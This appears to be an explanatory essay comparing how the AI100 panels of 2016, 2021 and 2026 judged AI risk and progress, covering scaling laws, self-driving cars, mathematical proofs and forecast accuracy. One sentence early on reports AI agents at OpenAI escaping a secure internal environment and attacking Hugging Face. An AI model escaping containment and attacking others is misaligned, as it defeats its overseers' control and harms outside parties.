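The 2026 panel also concluded that military AI had gone from a subject of speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts". The 2021 panel had recognized the subject's importance but discussed it mainly as a policy problem. International agreement has not kept up. The 2026 panel found that states have little consensus on how to govern AI and increasingly treat the question as one of national security. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross have warned that the world is dangerously close to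 letting machines target people on their own.

The 2026 panel broke most clearly with 2016 in its takeaway on more extreme dangers. It wrote that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" were now emerging, and that existing ethical concerns needed ever more attention. It kept the 2021 panel's concern with present harms and gave much more weight to dangers that Stone's 2016 panel had mostly set aside. The takeaway does not describe AI as an imminent threat to humankind, so it is still consistent with the narrowest reading of the 2016 verdict.

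Later events have undermined the broader reassurance. *AISN #79*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that in July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped a supposedly secure internal environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

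## How the assessment of progress changed from 2016 to 2021 and after

The first two panels judged risk partly by how far they expected AI to advance, and both thought general AI was a long way off. By November 2026, powerful general-purpose tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality" since 2021, according to a statement Constantin quotes from Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the third panel.

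### Specialized systems in 2016 and 2018

In the 2016 AI100 report, Stone's panel found no sign of a "general purpose" AI in any of the approaches it had considered. AI systems drew on common research, but each did a particular task, and each application took "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". The panel thought this explained why progress was so uneven across the eight areas of city life it examined.

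Two years later, Grosz and Stone gave three reasons for regarding a general-purpose capability, one that could make any device more intelligent, as science fiction:

- Different activities make very different demands on reasoning. A system that can drive a car needs other algorithms to fold laundry.
- The AI applications of the time relied on methods specific to one domain.
- People can do all these things, so they tend to assume that a machine that is good at one of them will be good at the others. This leads them astray.

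The second point was an accurate description of AI in 2018, and the third is still useful advice. The first was weak because two tasks can feel quite different to a person and still be solved by the same learning method, and Grosz and Stone offered no evidence that this was impossible. They were also describing AI as it stood and did not say how long a general-purpose capability would remain fiction.

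### What had advanced by 2021

Michael Littman's panel was most impressed by language and image processing. Neural network language models, which find patterns in large amounts of text to learn how people use words, had improved translation, speech recognition, writing aids and chatbots. Image software could recognize faces and produce realistic pictures of people who did not exist, though both uses had met a backlash. AI100's summary of SQ2, on the most important advances, also lists tools for detecting cancers and identifying eye and skin disorders, and software that helps banks detect money laundering.

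The language models were the hardest of these to fit into the 2016 account. As the panel explained in AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, developers had built them on the ability to predict words in sequence. The same models could then correct grammar, answer questions, write computer code, translate and summarize, though nobody had spent years building a separate system for each task.

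The panel also described faults in language systems. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could write passages that were hard to tell from a person's, but it often contradicted common sense, especially in long texts and conversations. Chatbots could also easily produce hateful language where a socially competent person would not.

### The grand challenges

For SQ3, the panel assessed progress against challenges that the AI pioneer Raj Reddy set for the field in a 1988 speech. It judged that researchers had fully or largely met four of them: a system that can read a textbook and answer questions about it, a world-champion chess machine, a car that avoids accidents and a telephone that translates. Mathematical discovery and a set of machine tools that could reproduce itself from local materials were still open challenges.

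Some of the newer challenges came with a clear test. RoboCup's organizers want a team of robots to beat the soccer World Cup champions by 2050. The panel illustrated this challenge with a photograph of Stone taking a shot against robots in Sydney in 2019. The goal of the AI Scientist challenge, also set for 2050, is a system that can choose its own research goals, run experiments and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

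According to Smith, the 2026 panel cited the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry as recognition that AI is transforming science. Those prizes went to human scientists, so they do not show that AI has met the challenge.

The 2021 panel found some less precise challenges just as inspiring. It wanted AI that could apply what it had learned to new situations, understand cause and effect, and recognize social norms. It also warned that research aimed too narrowly at test scores could lead the field away from AI that serves people's needs. The warning was sensible, but it made the panel's work harder to check later, because it is easier to verify that an AI has won a gold medal than that it understands cause and effect.

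### General AI and "building in how we think"

In its answer to SQ5, the panel said the field was still far from fully general AI but had made important progress on three capabilities. Systems could learn from raw, unlabeled data, a method that had made the transformer (a type of neural network) the usual choice for language. A single system could learn to solve problems in many domains without extensive retraining for each. Systems were also getting better at adapting knowledge from one task to another. But the panel thought AI would probably remain very far from human abilities unless researchers tied it more closely to the physical world.

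The wording of SQ12 echoes *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that because computing power keeps getting cheaper, general methods that can use more of it eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge of a problem. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition.

If Sutton is right, developers can expect more computing power and data to keep producing better AI. If not, progress from scaling will stall until researchers design the missing parts themselves.

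The panel expected progress to require both general methods and specialized, hand-designed ones. It accepted that general methods had been more successful in the 2010s, but thought they were now running into limits on computing power, model size and data, among other things. It suggested that the dominance of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, might be coming to an end.

The panel did know about the evidence for scaling. In SQ3 it noted that performance appeared to follow a power law, and cited *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan and colleagues (2020). They measured a model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next piece of text. As long as data and computing power did not hold the model back, its loss *L* fell with its number of adjustable parameters *N* roughly as

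*L* ∝ *N*^(−0.076)

A model ten times larger therefore has a loss about 16 percent lower, and one a hundred times larger has a loss about 30 percent lower. The gains are steady but require much larger models, and the formula does not predict which new abilities will come with them. A reader in 2021 could accept that the formula would hold for larger models and still doubt that one of them would be able to prove a theorem.

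The panel doubted that scale would be enough. Right after mentioning the power law, it wrote that many researchers believed major advances would depend on better generalization, which would probably require combining statistical learning with symbolic reasoning (the use of explicit logical rules).

### Self-driving cars

Stone's panel wrote in 2016 that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace". Stone and colleagues credited data and connectivity with making self-driving cars possible. Grosz and Stone repeated the forecast in 2018 but changed "will" to "may".

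By 2021 even the softer version looked optimistic. Littman's panel reported in SQ2 that the predicted rapid progress in fully autonomous driving had "failed to materialize", though driverless vehicles had started operating in a few places. This corrected the 2016 forecast. The summary of the annotations by Littman and colleagues does not assess the forecast's accuracy.

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in some cities. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, gives more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The sample is large, but Waymo chose the comparison method.

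The technology still has trouble with unusual situations, too. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

Whether this is "commonplace" depends on where a person lives. If all of Waymo's rides took place in the United States, there would be roughly one a week for every 700 residents. The 2016 panel was looking ahead to 2030, so its forecast may yet come true for the typical North American city, but most people would not call a wait of ten years or more "soon".

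### Mathematical discovery

Progress in mathematics went the other way. The 2021 panel said that computers could already check proofs and find some by brute force. The remaining challenge was for AI to come up with an interesting new conjecture and prove it in a way people could understand.

The panel also described the related challenge of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The challenge also required solutions that a computer could check within ten minutes, and the score alone does not show that Deep Think met this condition.

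On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, as Understanding AI explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

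This goes well beyond a high-school competition, but it matches only part of the panel's description. A person, Bernhard Riemann, made the conjecture. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, so this proof alone does not settle how independently AI can make discoveries. Nobody can read 17 million lines in the ordinary way, although a version of 76,000 lines followed on November 25. Still, AI found a proof that had eluded mathematicians for more than 160 years, which most people in 2021 would have considered the hardest part.

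The 2026 panel had already listed mathematics, along with software development and the creative industries, among the fields AI was transforming that people had thought were beyond its reach. The panel also warned that its report would soon be out of date, and the Riemann proof came ten days after publication.

### Why insiders underestimated scaling

The 2026 panel concluded that even five years earlier, few people had predicted the state AI would reach. Stanford HAI's abstract for Wooldridge's November 18 talk takes it as settled that insiders underestimated "how far scaling the transformer would go".

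The text of the 2021 report suggests an explanation for the panel's mistake. The panel had seen the scaling curve, but it took the weaknesses of the models of the time, such as their poor grasp of cause and effect, as signs that some ingredient was missing. Many of those weaknesses shrank as developers made models larger and trained them differently. The panel's experts had also spent their careers studying reasoning, robotics and human thought, which may have led them to expect the missing ingredient to come from such work. This last point is a guess, but it would explain why a panel that covered more fields than the first one made the same kind of mistake.

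Other forecasters were too cautious as well. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier study in which experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, including one in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

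These results weaken the idea that AI100 went wrong by relying on insiders, since outsiders did no better. But they don't show that the boldest predictions deserve trust. Of the five prominent forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, only the one about the Olympiad medal had come true. Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies who expected too much by 2025. Five forecasts are too few to support a general rule, but they fit Todd's finding that company leaders tended to be right about the direction of change but expected it too soon.

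### The 2026 panel on the limits of scaling

The third panel credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but said scaling was running into constraints because new, high-quality data was becoming scarce and the computing power for the most advanced models cost too much. The panel expected developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and inference-time compute, or giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer.

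Littman's panel had also thought that general methods were running short of computing power and data, but five years of rapid scaling followed, which is a reason for caution about the new warning. But the 2026 panel made a narrower claim. It expected the source of progress to change but did not predict a slowdown, and it said the next five years should be just as surprising if the current pace continues.

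Other evidence from 2026 supports the view that progress has not slowed. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* says that capability is accelerating and that several models match or exceed human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. It also reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent in one year. That rise is less persuasive because OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the test's problems during training, as the research group Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

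Cost has not stopped the leading companies either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate about ninety times what it spent in 2023. Some of this pays for serving customers, so it does not directly measure how fast training is growing. But the 2026 panel found that AI was "not yet paying its way", and investors may eventually refuse to fund larger models even if they would work better.

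It is also debatable whether the newer methods are an alternative to scaling. Todd lists four drivers of recent progress: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, more computing power when answering, and software that lets models act as agents. The first three are general methods that improve with more computing power, as Sutton would have expected. The fourth leaves more room for human design and best supports the compromise Littman's panel reached on SQ12.

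### Which statements held up

In the table below, a description of AI counts as having held if it was accurate when written, even if AI later changed. A claim about what AI would need, or when something would happen, counts as having held only if it matched later events.

| Statement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2016: No general-purpose AI exists, and each application takes years of tailored work | Held | This was true of the systems in use in 2016. By 2021, single language models could do many tasks. |
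| 2021: Fully autonomous driving has progressed more slowly than people predicted | Held | Driverless vehicles ran only in selected places. |
| 2021: The field is far from fully general AI | Held | GPT-3 was versatile but unreliable, particularly in long texts and conversations. |
| 2018: Different activities require very different algorithms | Failed for language and reasoning | One type of neural network learned to translate, write code and do mathematics. |
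| 2021: Robust generalization will probably require symbolic reasoning | Mostly failed | Neural networks made most of the gains, though some work, such as the Riemann proof, also uses symbolic checkers. |
| 2021: The dominance of deep learning may be ending | Failed | Deep learning produced the main advances of the next five years. |
| 2021: AI will probably stay very far from human abilities without closer ties to the physical world | Failed for intellectual work | Models reached human baselines in science and mathematics without such ties. |
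| 2016: Autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace | Too vague | The panel gave neither a date nor a share of journeys. |
| 2016: Home robots will stay limited to narrow uses for the foreseeable future | Too vague | The panel did not define "narrow" or set an end date. |
| 2021: Much more powerful systems will need to understand causal relationships | Too vague | The panel proposed no test to distinguish causal understanding from good prediction. |

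The result for ties to the physical world is the most open to dispute. The panel didn't specify which "human abilities" it meant, so someone thinking of cooking or nursing could still defend the statement. The AI Index results are for questions that a model can answer on a screen.
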